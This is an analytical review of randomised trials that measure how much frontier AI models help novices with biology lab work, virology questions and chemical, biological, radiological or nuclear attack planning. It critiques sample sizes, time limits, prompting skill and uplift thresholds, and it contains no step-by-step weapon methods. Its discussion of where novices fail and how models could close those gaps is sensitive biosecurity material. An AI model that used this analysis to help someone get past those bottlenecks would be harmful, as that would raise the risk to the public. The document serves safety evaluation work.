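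The paper suggests that using the models well may have required more prompting skill than participants had or developed during the course. That is possible, but the lack of a link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded fits other explanations just as well. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer however often people ask, heavy users will do no better than light ones.

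Participants' own opinions are also hard to interpret. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the treatment arm lost some faith in the models, while those in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants in both arms named YouTube as a helpful resource most often. But people with access to several models could each name a different one, so YouTube's lead over any single model doesn't show that it helped more than the models did together.

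### Planning, forecasts and time

Active Site chose its sample size using success rates from pilot simulations. It expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were far lower.

| Task | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
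| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Estimates from the pilots were close for cell culture without AI but far off for the rest. Active Site expected the models to help most at cloning, adding 27 points, and to add only 5 at cell culture. The largest gain was instead at cell culture, about 14 points, and the models added nothing at cloning.

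Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists' medians were 30% and 40%, while those of the people with strong forecasting records were 8% and 16%. The difference between medians is only a rough measure of expected uplift, but it was around 10 points for both groups. The virologists' larger error was in overestimating how much novices could do without AI.

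After seeing the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Because so few participants completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, attributes the low completion rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the participants' inexperience and the "compressed timeframe".

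The total of 156 hours also overstates how long people had for each task. Active Site released the tasks in stages, and the RNA task opened only at session 23. That left at most 17 sessions, which participants had to split between the RNA task and any other unfinished tasks. Participants could start virus production only after they had succeeded at cell culture. Half the treatment arm had done so by day 31 after the cell culture task opened, and half the control arm by day 45. With about 53 days available, the typical treatment participant had roughly three weeks left for virus production, and the typical control participant had about eight days.

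So participants had little time to turn the models' clearest benefit, faster progress at cell culture, into completed sequences. A longer trial might therefore have shown more uplift, or it might have shown less because the slower control participants would have had time to catch up. More participants completed the early steps in the treatment arm, which is consistent with either outcome, since some of them may have been stuck on problems that extra weeks wouldn't fix.

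The available models changed during the trial. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, when participants had settled habits and little time left to learn what the new models did better. The result therefore mostly reflects the models available in June 2025 and provides very little evidence about GPT-5.

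### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

The trial paper seemed to show that the treatment arm planned its cloning well but then failed at the lab work. Of the 77 participants, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests were correct by the paper's count. Only 12 people then succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains that many of the requests counted as correct included the right pieces of DNA along with several wrong ones. Someone could order everything that looked plausible, use the wrong pieces and still count as having chosen correctly. The researchers therefore recorded what each person used in their last attempt.

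| Cloning task, treatment arm | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

On this count, 31 of the 65 people who failed had a plan that couldn't have worked, 17 never requested materials, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded at the bench, compared with 21% on the original count.

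In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice about which pieces and method to choose, even though this problem can be solved at a computer, where one would expect a language model to be most useful. That fits an odd result in the original data, where people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than controls did but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

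The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because participants with a bad plan may have been less careful in general and might also have failed at the bench. The figure is also somewhat uncertain because it is based on each participant's last attempt. Someone who began with the right plan, made a practical mistake and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure.

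By a rough estimate, better advice could have turned the treatment arm's small deficit at cloning into an uplift of between 5 and 14 points. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the treatment arm, compared with 18% of the controls. If the 31 people with bad plans were only half as likely as the other 29 to succeed at the bench, even with a workable plan, the figure for the treatment arm would be 24%.

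### Prompt quality and newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mid-2025 models' serious mistakes. The newer models also handled low-quality prompts much better. The finding about prompts is more direct evidence about tool proficiency than the token counts, because it concerns how people asked rather than how much. It implies that the quality of the older models' advice depended partly on the user.

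It's hard to tell how much weak models and weak users each contributed to the bad plans. If a model answers a clear, complete question correctly but a vague one wrongly, either a better model or a better user could have prevented the mistake. A proficient user might also have asked all three companies' models and noticed when their answers differed. A novice who received one confident answer had little reason to doubt it.

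As models become less sensitive to wording, proficiency at prompting should matter less. Let *g* be the chance of correct advice after a good prompt, *p* the chance after a poor one and *s* the share of prompts that are good. The overall chance of correct advice is

*sg* + (1 − *s*)*p*

and training that raises *s* by some amount raises the overall chance by that amount times (*g* − *p*). With invented figures, say an older model scores 80% on good prompts and 40% on poor ones. A course that lifts the share of good prompts from 20% to 60% then adds 16 points. For a newer model that scores 95% and 90%, the same course adds only 2.

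In this example, the newer model improves advice by 50 points for someone who writes only poor prompts and by 15 for someone who writes only good ones. Because ordinary users gain most, the average uplift in a trial could rise quickly even if the best users' uplift barely changes. A trial of mid-2025 models with poorly trained participants is therefore an especially bad guide to what the same people could do a year later.

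Newer models still depend on their users in other ways. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), the company Gamow Labs gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but often failed to apply it unprompted. Writing such a hint requires knowing which part of the evidence matters. A prompting course won't teach a novice that, so subject knowledge may remain important for using a model effectively even after careful wording stops mattering.

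Better advice also doesn't guarantee better laboratory results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan cloning work from a single request, using a simulator that can't reproduce all the variation in materials and handling. It doesn't show whether the plans help anyone in the lab.

### How much hands-on skill explains

Many people had expected practical skill to be the main obstacle. Tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words, has long been a reason to doubt that written instructions could make a novice capable in the laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary written before the reanalysis, took the Active Site result as evidence that dexterity and familiarity with equipment remained significant barriers. It cited YouTube's popularity as a sign that people learn such skills better from demonstrations than from text.

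Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this lumps together very different abilities. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills. Jia and colleagues also work at SecureBio, and Mak helped write the reanalysis, so the two publications are not independent.

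The trial supports the view that novices can learn basic laboratory skills. Half the control arm met the standard for measuring liquids within about three days, with no teacher and no AI. More than half later succeeded at cell culture, which involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

Practical skill was still a serious obstacle. Of the 29 people whose cloning plan could have worked, 17 failed. Practical skill may have mattered even more in virus production, where few people succeeded in either arm. But many had so little time for that task that their failures are hard to interpret. The people who never requested cloning materials are even harder to classify. Some had left the trial, and others may have been busy with cell culture or unsure where to begin.

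Bad plans explain more of the cloning failures than poor technique does, and the models' mistakes were a large part of the reason for the bad plans. More skilful users would probably have avoided some of those mistakes, but the trial doesn't show how many. Weak models are the best single explanation for the lack of uplift in cloning. In cell culture, by contrast, the models gave usable instructions and probably helped.

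A repeat with 2026 models might still not show a large effect on the main outcome. Of the 12 people in the treatment arm who succeeded at cloning, four completed all three core tasks. If the same proportion had done so in the two hypothetical cases above, between 8% and 11% of the arm would have completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of the controls. A trial of this size would usually miss a difference that small. After learning the 2025 results, but before the reanalysis, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted a completion rate of 7% for people with models in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The reanalysis is a reason to expect more than 7%, especially if newer models also help with virus production, where the trial left the most room for improvement.

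## Scale AI and SecureBio's trial with many models and up to 13 hours

In 2025 Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models, ran a trial with SecureBio. Participants answered biology questions and solved biology-related coding problems at a computer, with no laboratory work. The models were from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial, but this time they clearly helped.

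People with AI access could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models through one interface. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, at most once an hour, to search the web and write a report. Zhang and colleagues offered so many models because a real attacker could put the same question to several and compare the answers.

### Participants and tasks

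Ten participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Practice therefore improved performance in both conditions about equally, though anything people learned from the models and reused on the internet-only questions would shrink the measured uplift.

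The other 47 participants had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them did a single long coding task, and the researchers randomly decided whether each person could use models for it. They had much less time than the first group to get used to the tools, and the paper mentions no onboarding for either group.

| Task set | Subject | Time limit per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
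| Long-Form Virology | A multi-step virology design problem | 13 hours | 1 |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with short answers | 6 hours | 20 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding for biology | 5 hours | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
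| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research skills | 1.5 hours | 28 |

The 13-hour limit applied to only one task, which began with two hours of reading. The limit was 90 minutes for 168 of the 210 tasks.

### What the models added

Participants answered about 5% of questions correctly without models and about 17% with them, after adjustment for variability. They did better with models on seven of the eight task sets. The average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

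The paper's abstract says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, which is 18% and close to the reported figure. The two measures differ more when success is common. If half the answers without models had been right, the same odds ratio would imply 81% with them, only 1.6 times as many. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with models if accuracy without them was 5%.

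The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* repeats the claim of a fourfold gain in accuracy. It also points out that a novice could plan an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, which would make results from computer-based tasks more directly relevant. Participants with models still got more than four in five answers wrong, so the trial conflicts less with the weak laboratory result than the fourfold gain suggests.

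The results for six of the eight task sets come from the same ten people. Their hundreds of answers provide a good estimate of how much models helped those ten, but not of how much the effect varies between users. The coding tasks had about 15 participants each. On one of them, the average score was 77.8% with models and 16.7% without, which is consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six without. On another, everyone in both arms scored zero.

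### Scores at half-hour intervals

Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and said how confident they were. On most task sets, the scores of people with models rose as they worked, while the scores of people without them barely moved. If the researchers had stopped everyone after 30 minutes, they would probably have reported a smaller uplift.

A trial with a shorter time limit would still have found some uplift. On the three task sets where participants had to pick out all the true statements from a list, people with models were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint than people without them. Unlike in the toy time curve, learning the tools didn't put them behind at first, probably because a chatbot takes little time to learn and the ten participants had two months to practise.

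The checkpoints don't show exactly what a shorter trial would have found. A participant with an hour left may submit a rough guess at a checkpoint, but would try to finish if that were the deadline. A real 30-minute trial might therefore have produced better answers than the first checkpoint did.

Participants could also stop early if they thought they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. This rule relied on their judgement, which was poor. When they said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45% with models and 35% without. Most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so, like OpenAI's participants, they had less reason than an attacker to keep going.

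Long-Form Virology had the longest time limit but showed no uplift. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every participant got the main scientific paper on the subject and two hours to read it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting a paper, so the models had less to contribute. That is plausible, although with so few people the result could also be due to chance. Extra time increases uplift only if the model keeps providing something the control group lacks.

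### The comparison with experts

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The novices scored 41.3% to the experts' 31.0% on human pathogens, and 27.7% to 22.2% on virology. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Because the two groups differed in expertise, access to models and time, the comparison doesn't show that a novice with models would beat an expert who had the same 90 minutes, let alone one who also had the models.

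Novices without models gained little from the longer limit, but experts might have gained much more, because they know what to search for and can understand what they find. On virology, novices without models scored 5.1% with up to 90 minutes, less than a quarter of the experts' score in 30 minutes or less.

The experts had an advantage over the novices because their questions were chosen to match their own fields. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the virology test, experts averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes the 31% reference score for human pathogens as coming from questions tailored to each expert's field.

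A fairer comparison would use the novices' answers at the 30-minute checkpoint, because no expert had more than 30 minutes. Scores on human pathogens rose over the session, so the novices' lead at 30 minutes was smaller than the final ten points and may not have existed.

### Models working alone

The standalone model score, achieved with no human user, can be used to check how well participants drew out the models' abilities. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5%, and novices with models scored 42.2%. On molecular biology, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%.

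Suppose a model alone is right on a share *m* of questions. Its users keep a share *k* of its right answers and correct a share *f* of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

*mk* + (1 − *m*)*f*

With the LAB-Bench figures, *k* can be at most 0.422/0.605, or 70%, even if users never corrected a mistake. Users therefore lost at least 30% of the right answers they would have got by copying the best model's answers. They had the full written question and could have pasted it into the model.

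The gap shows that participants left some of the models' ability unused, but not why. They might have asked badly, rejected good answers, or used a weaker model. The researchers also identified the best model after marking the answers, whereas participants had to guess which one to trust. On human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and the average model alone scored 41.1%, so novices did about as well as if they had picked a model at random and copied its answers. Because users can match a model by copying it, the absence of a gap would not prove that they were skilled.

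Strict marking can turn small changes to a model's answers into a large gap between the model's score and the user's. On three of the task sets, an answer counted as right only if the participant correctly judged every statement in a list of four to ten. Suppose a model gets half of its eight-statement lists completely right, and a user changes 5% of its judgements at random. Only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the right lists stay right, so the score drops from 50% to about a third. A user who agreed with the model 95% of the time would therefore look very bad at using it. This can't explain the gap on LAB-Bench, which asked for a single choice per question.

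On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model alone (21.1%) and the average model (10.7%). Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin because the set had only 18 questions and one participant per question, so a single answer changed the score by at least 5.6 points, nearly the whole lead over the best model. Users could also search the web, and some found the questions posted online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on this set early.

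### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them what conditions might be responsible and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use whatever sources they normally used at home.

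The models alone, when given the full description, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. According to the paper's abstract, neither result was better than the control group's, but people using the models were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times higher.

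Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see at what point users missed the right answer. On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, 26 points below what the models scored on their own. The users' final answers scored at least another 34 points lower. But users weren't simply ignoring good advice, since the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those were right. Of the conditions that users put in their answers, 38.7% were right, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

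Users also left out important details. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a dangerous brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. One mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly and got advice to seek emergency care. The other left that out and got advice to lie down in a dark room. Users need medical knowledge to recognise that the suddenness matters.

Poor use of chatbots does not explain the whole 60-point gap. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between a patient's vague concern and a description that a clinician could use. The models working alone received a complete description, while users had to decide what to tell the models. The gap in Scale AI's trial is smaller but easier to interpret, because users and models both received fully written questions.

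The two trials also had opposite results on uplift, probably because their control groups had such different starting points. Members of the public know something about common illnesses, and many looked them up on the National Health Service website. Novices answering virology questions had much less to draw on. Bean and colleagues' participants also used models from 2024 and had less reason to persevere, since they earned £2.25 for two scenarios.

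Having another model play the user would be a cheaper way to study user skill, but simulated users can't yet replace human participants in a study of tool proficiency. When Bean and colleagues tried simulating patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' performance on a scenario also showed no relationship to how difficult real users found it.

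### When people improve on the model

Scale AI's result fits a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), the combination did better than either alone where people alone were better than the AI.

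The formula above helps explain this. If a model scores 60.5% and its user can correct only 5% of its mistakes, the user will score lower than the model after losing about 3% of its right answers. A user who can correct 40% of the mistakes can lose about 26% before that happens. Novices in virology are probably close to the first case.

People working with a model can also outperform it, even when the model alone is better than they are. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The people scored 55.5% alone and GPT-4o scored 71% alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. Working with the model even improved their performance on questions that it could not solve by itself. A safety evaluation that relied on the model's standalone score could therefore underestimate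 what a capable user can do with it.

### Combining several models

About 83% of participants in Scale AI's trial tried to verify something a model had told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These figures are based on a language model's labelling of participants' notes. The percentages are consistent with a total of 77 people, but the trial had only 57, so some people were probably counted more than once.

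The often-quoted finding that 89.6% of participants had no difficulty with safeguards also comes from their notes. It is the share whose notes didn't mention any difficulty, so it includes any participants who ran into a refusal but didn't write about it.

Someone who consults several models will often see them disagree. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models that each scored above 60% on two question sets. Pairs of these models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in one set and 17% to 32% in the other.

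How much a second model helps depends on how well the user resolves such disagreements. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions and disagree on 30%, and exactly one is right whenever they disagree. Both are then right on 55% of questions. A user who picks the right answer with probability *q* when the models disagree scores 0.55 + 0.30*q*. Choosing at random gives 70%, the same as using one model, while always choosing correctly gives 85%. On the remaining 15% of questions, both models give the same wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

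When models disagree, a novice who can't judge the biology may do little better than chance at picking the right answer. Disagreement is still a useful sign that a question needs more work. In one virology task, Claude and Gemini contradicted each other, and the participant did outside research to settle the matter. Such research takes time, which is another reason a shorter time limit could reduce the benefit of having several models.

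People who regularly use several models mostly choose between them deliberately, but they don't always compare the models' answers. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten such users for four days. All ten had a main model and turned to others as needed, and five gave each stage of a task to the model they thought best at it. Four checked important information across models, usually in a single step. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining the background to another was too much trouble, and three still favoured a model because of an early good impression. A study of ten people in their twenties can't show how common these practices are, but it suggests that participants given several models may not check one against another.

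Scale AI's participants didn't always know what their tools could do. One complained that language models lacked current internet access, although Deep Research could search the web. Participants used Deep Research on only 37.5% of the tasks where they had models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices may have scored below the models partly because they relied on them too little, and report that people who deferred to the models more tended to do better. This is to be expected on questions where the best model is much stronger than the user. But deferring more would be a bad strategy on a task where the models are often confidently wrong, as they were about cloning in Active Site's trial. Users need to know when to defer, and novices have little basis for judging that.

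Some participants in both groups already had experience of prompt engineering or evaluating language models, and the sample included expert red teamers, according to the paper. The ten who answered the written questions also had two months of practice, so they were probably better with chatbots than most people. They still did worse than the best models, which suggests that general familiarity with chatbots is not enough to match them. The paper doesn't report whether the experienced participants gained more than the others, and ten people would hardly be enough to settle the question.

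Riedl and Weidmann offer a way to measure this skill instead of asking people about their experience. They estimated how well each person did alone and with AI, and found that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI could not be predicted from their ability to work alone. People who were better at inferring what information the model had did better with it but no better on their own. The estimates describe how the skill varies across a population but are not precise enough to rank individuals, so a trial could not yet use them to identify its most proficient users.

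## Amazon's trial with 527 novices and assigned attacker profiles

Scale AI's trial had too few people to show whether experienced AI users gained more from AI. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a trial about nine times as large, published in July 2026. Its 527 participants each planned an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, without carrying out any part of it, and 67 experts graded the plans.

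Companies often promise in their safety policies to act if a model would help a non-expert produce such a weapon, but they rarely define how much help counts. Gupta and colleagues wanted to test for such help against a threshold set in advance, which they call "material uplift".

### Who could take part

Amazon and Nemesys invited over 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered and completed a survey about their studies and experience with language models. Staff checked each registrant by hand and assigned those who qualified to the weapon type that matched their knowledge. Each weapon type had its own limits.

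| Weapon type | Minimum knowledge | Maximum knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or similar | An unfinished major or minor in the field |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with some radiation or nuclear coursework |
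| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

Gupta and colleagues excluded people below the minimum because, they argue, someone without basic scientific literacy can't turn a model's instructions into action and would face so many other obstacles that the model would add little risk. The nuclear scenario had no minimum because it was about smuggling material, a skill no ordinary degree teaches.

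They also give two reasons for the maximum skill level. More skilled people could already plan an attack without a model, so including them would mix existing ability with uplift and inflate the result. And most safety policies are meant to address whether a model enables people who were not a threat before.

The second reason is sound, but the worry about inflation is mistaken because random assignment balances existing ability across the groups. Including experts could even lower the average uplift if they have little left to gain.

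The trial couldn't test the assumption behind the minimum, because nobody had to carry out a plan. On written tasks, people without scientific training can gain a lot from models, as participants with backgrounds in English and film did in Scale AI's trial. A minimum like the one for biology would also have excluded RAND's top-scoring black team. Amazon's trial set no minimum or maximum for skill with AI.

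### Balancing the groups on AI experience

Gupta and colleagues tried to give each group roughly equal proportions of people at every level of prior experience with language models. This balancing removes most of the risk that groups differ in experience by chance. Without it, one group of about 45, the size the trial used for each weapon type, could easily have 10 percentage points more experienced users than another.

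Registrants also described their experience before they knew whether they would get the model, whereas Active Site collected its baseline surveys several days into its trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the earlier timing on the grounds that AI literacy and subject knowledge are likely to affect uplift more than any other traits. It also recommends randomising participants within each level of experience and publishing how well the groups matched. Gupta and colleagues describe their study as a randomised trial but don't explain how they randomised participants or publish how well the groups matched.

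The measured uplift is still an average across whatever mix of users signed up, and the paper doesn't describe that mix. Registrants also reported their own experience, and such self-reports are a poor guide to skill.

The paper doesn't report whether experienced users gained more than others, although Amazon has the data to check. If half the participants count as experienced, the trial would probably miss a difference in uplift smaller than about one standard deviation of the plan scores for a single weapon type, or about half a standard deviation with all four types pooled. Half a standard deviation is still a large difference, but no earlier trial of attack planning could have detected one that small.

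### Hours and onboarding

The first day's session lasted six hours. Only one group attended the second day's session, which lasted four hours. Participants spent part of the first session on activities meant to keep them engaged.

The paper reports no training in using the model. Participants received a completed sample plan beforehand to show how much detail to include. They also had a facilitator, shared with roughly 5 to 15 others, who checked in on them and dealt with technical problems. People new to chatbots therefore had to learn during the planning session, while those without the model used a search engine they already knew. Amazon also hid the model's identity behind the name "FarSite", so nobody could draw on experience with that model.

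Participants still used the AI heavily. They held 6,829 conversations with it, about 19 for each plan made with its help, and sent at least eight prompts an hour on average, compared with about six in Active Site's trial. Low use is therefore unlikely to explain a lack of uplift, though these figures don't measure how good the prompts were.

Amazon tried to account for the short sessions in its grading instructions. It told the technical experts that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and that they should not mark down a plan for using brief bullet points if its author could probably have added detail given more time. This is reasonable if the author knew the answer but hadn't written it out, but the graders had to guess whether that was the case. They may also have given plans written without the model credit for detail that their authors could never have supplied, which would shrink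 the measured uplift. Grading instructions also cannot account for what a person might have learned about using the model in those extra weeks.

### The effect of a second day

Participants worked in one of three groups. The numbers below add up to 531 rather than 527, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plan without the model | Revise with the model | 178 |
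| B | Plan without the model | Absent | 178 |
| C | Plan with the model | Absent | 175 |

Gupta and colleagues estimate two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, measured by comparing group C's plans with the day 1 plans of groups A and B. "Revisionist" uplift is its help in improving an existing plan, measured by comparing group A's day 2 plans with the same people's day 1 plans.

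Measuring revision separately is a good idea. By the second day, participants know the task and where their plan is weak, so they can ask the model more precise questions. This may be closer to how a serious attacker would use the model.

But the estimate for revision mixes the model's help with the effect of a second day of work. If the model improves a revised plan by *r* points and four more hours of work without it would have improved the plan by *d* points, group A's scores rise by *r* + *d*. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this among the standard threats to a trial, because people get better with practice whether or not they have AI. The fixed order in Meta's trial caused the same problem.

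The trial lacks a comparison group that plans without the model on day 1 and revises without it on day 2. That group's improvement would measure *d*, and subtracting it from group A's improvement would give *r*. If group A's average rose by 1.2 points and the new group's by 0.9, the model would account for only 0.3 of the 1.2 points.

Amazon could have brought Group B back for four hours with only a search engine, without recruiting anyone new. Group B had already planned for a day without the model, and the extra session would have added about 18% to the total hours that participants worked.

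*d* could also be negative, if people were tired or bored on the second day or spoiled a sound plan by adding to it. The experts' ratings suggest that the second day mattered. Those who judged the operational side, such as evading the police, gave revised plans a better chance of delivering the weapon than plans that group C wrote from scratch with the model. The averages were 28% against 17% for chemical plans, 29% against 21% for biological ones and 28% against 21% for radiological ones. Participants who revised plans had the model for two hours less than group C but worked for ten hours in total instead of six. Extra time is an obvious explanation, although starting without the model may also have helped.

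### A rule that requires both effects

Gupta and colleagues use a strict rule to limit the effect of this problem. They count a model as giving material uplift only if the same measure of plan quality improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures tested, and must equal at least a tenth of the scale, which is one point for accuracy or completeness. On a similar scale, the 0.88-point gain in accuracy by OpenAI's experts would have fallen just short.

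Under this rule, a second day of work can't by itself produce a finding of material uplift. Everyone in the generative comparison worked for the same six hours, so *d* doesn't affect it. Even if revision raised scores a lot, a useless model would pass the threshold only if chance also produced a large gap on day 1.

Revised chemical plans improved on some operational measures, but the generative comparison showed no matching gain, so the improvement did not count as material uplift under the rule. The paper still recommends that Amazon investigate why the model improved these plans, though Amazon should first find out whether the model caused the improvement.

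Both comparisons use group A's first-day scores, so they are not fully independent. If group A happened to do badly on day 1, the model would look better in both.

Requiring two effects also makes it easier to miss a real one. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the chance that both do is between 64% and 80%. A negative *d* would lower it further. A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch but didn't help them revise plans would pass as safe, although an attacker needs only one of the two. The rule guards well against false alarms, but a company worried about missing a danger should also look at each comparison separately.

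In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that writing and revising a plan are different abilities. They may be right, but the added day or access to other tools could also explain some of the contrast. They write that people without the model had internet search "instead", so it is unclear whether those with the model could also search the web. If they couldn't, group C had the model in place of search, while group A had already spent a day searching.

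### Uplift only in the radiological domain

Only the radiological domain met the threshold for material uplift. The paper's text describes this uplift as generative and technical, meaning that the model improved the science in plans written from scratch. The threshold also requires a gain in revision. The text doesn't describe one for the radiological domain, although the results table marks the threshold as met.

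| Weapon type | Plans made with the model | Rated expert-level | Experts' estimate of successful delivery | Threshold from past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The experts judged that the model taught at the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD about as often for chemical plans as for radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Participants planning chemical attacks may have been able to find equally good information by searching, or they may have failed to use what the model told them. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because the experts did not rate the level of instruction for plans made without the model, and Amazon did not have the model write plans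 by itself for them to grade.

The estimates of successful delivery are also hard to compare across weapon types. Amazon based each threshold on how often known plots or thefts had succeeded, so the weapon type with the lowest success rate got the lowest threshold. The radiological threshold is based on three successes in 42 plots. The 23% that exceeded it would have fallen below the chemical and biological thresholds. However, these estimates were a supplementary test and did not determine whether uplift was material.

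Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's abilities vary by domain, but the participants also varied. Everyone in the radiological group had taken a course covering radiation, which is a more specialised requirement than a chemistry course, so they may have been better able to question the model and use its answers. Each domain also had its own scenario. Separate technical experts graded the chemical and biological plans, while largely the same experts graded the radiological and nuclear plans. The trial therefore can't show whether the radiological result differed because of the model, the participants, the task or the grading.

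Amazon had probably reported the same trial six months earlier. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Nemesys with "nearly 800 participants" that also found uplift only in the radiological domain. Neither paper mentions the other's participant count. The larger number may include people whose plans Amazon could not use.

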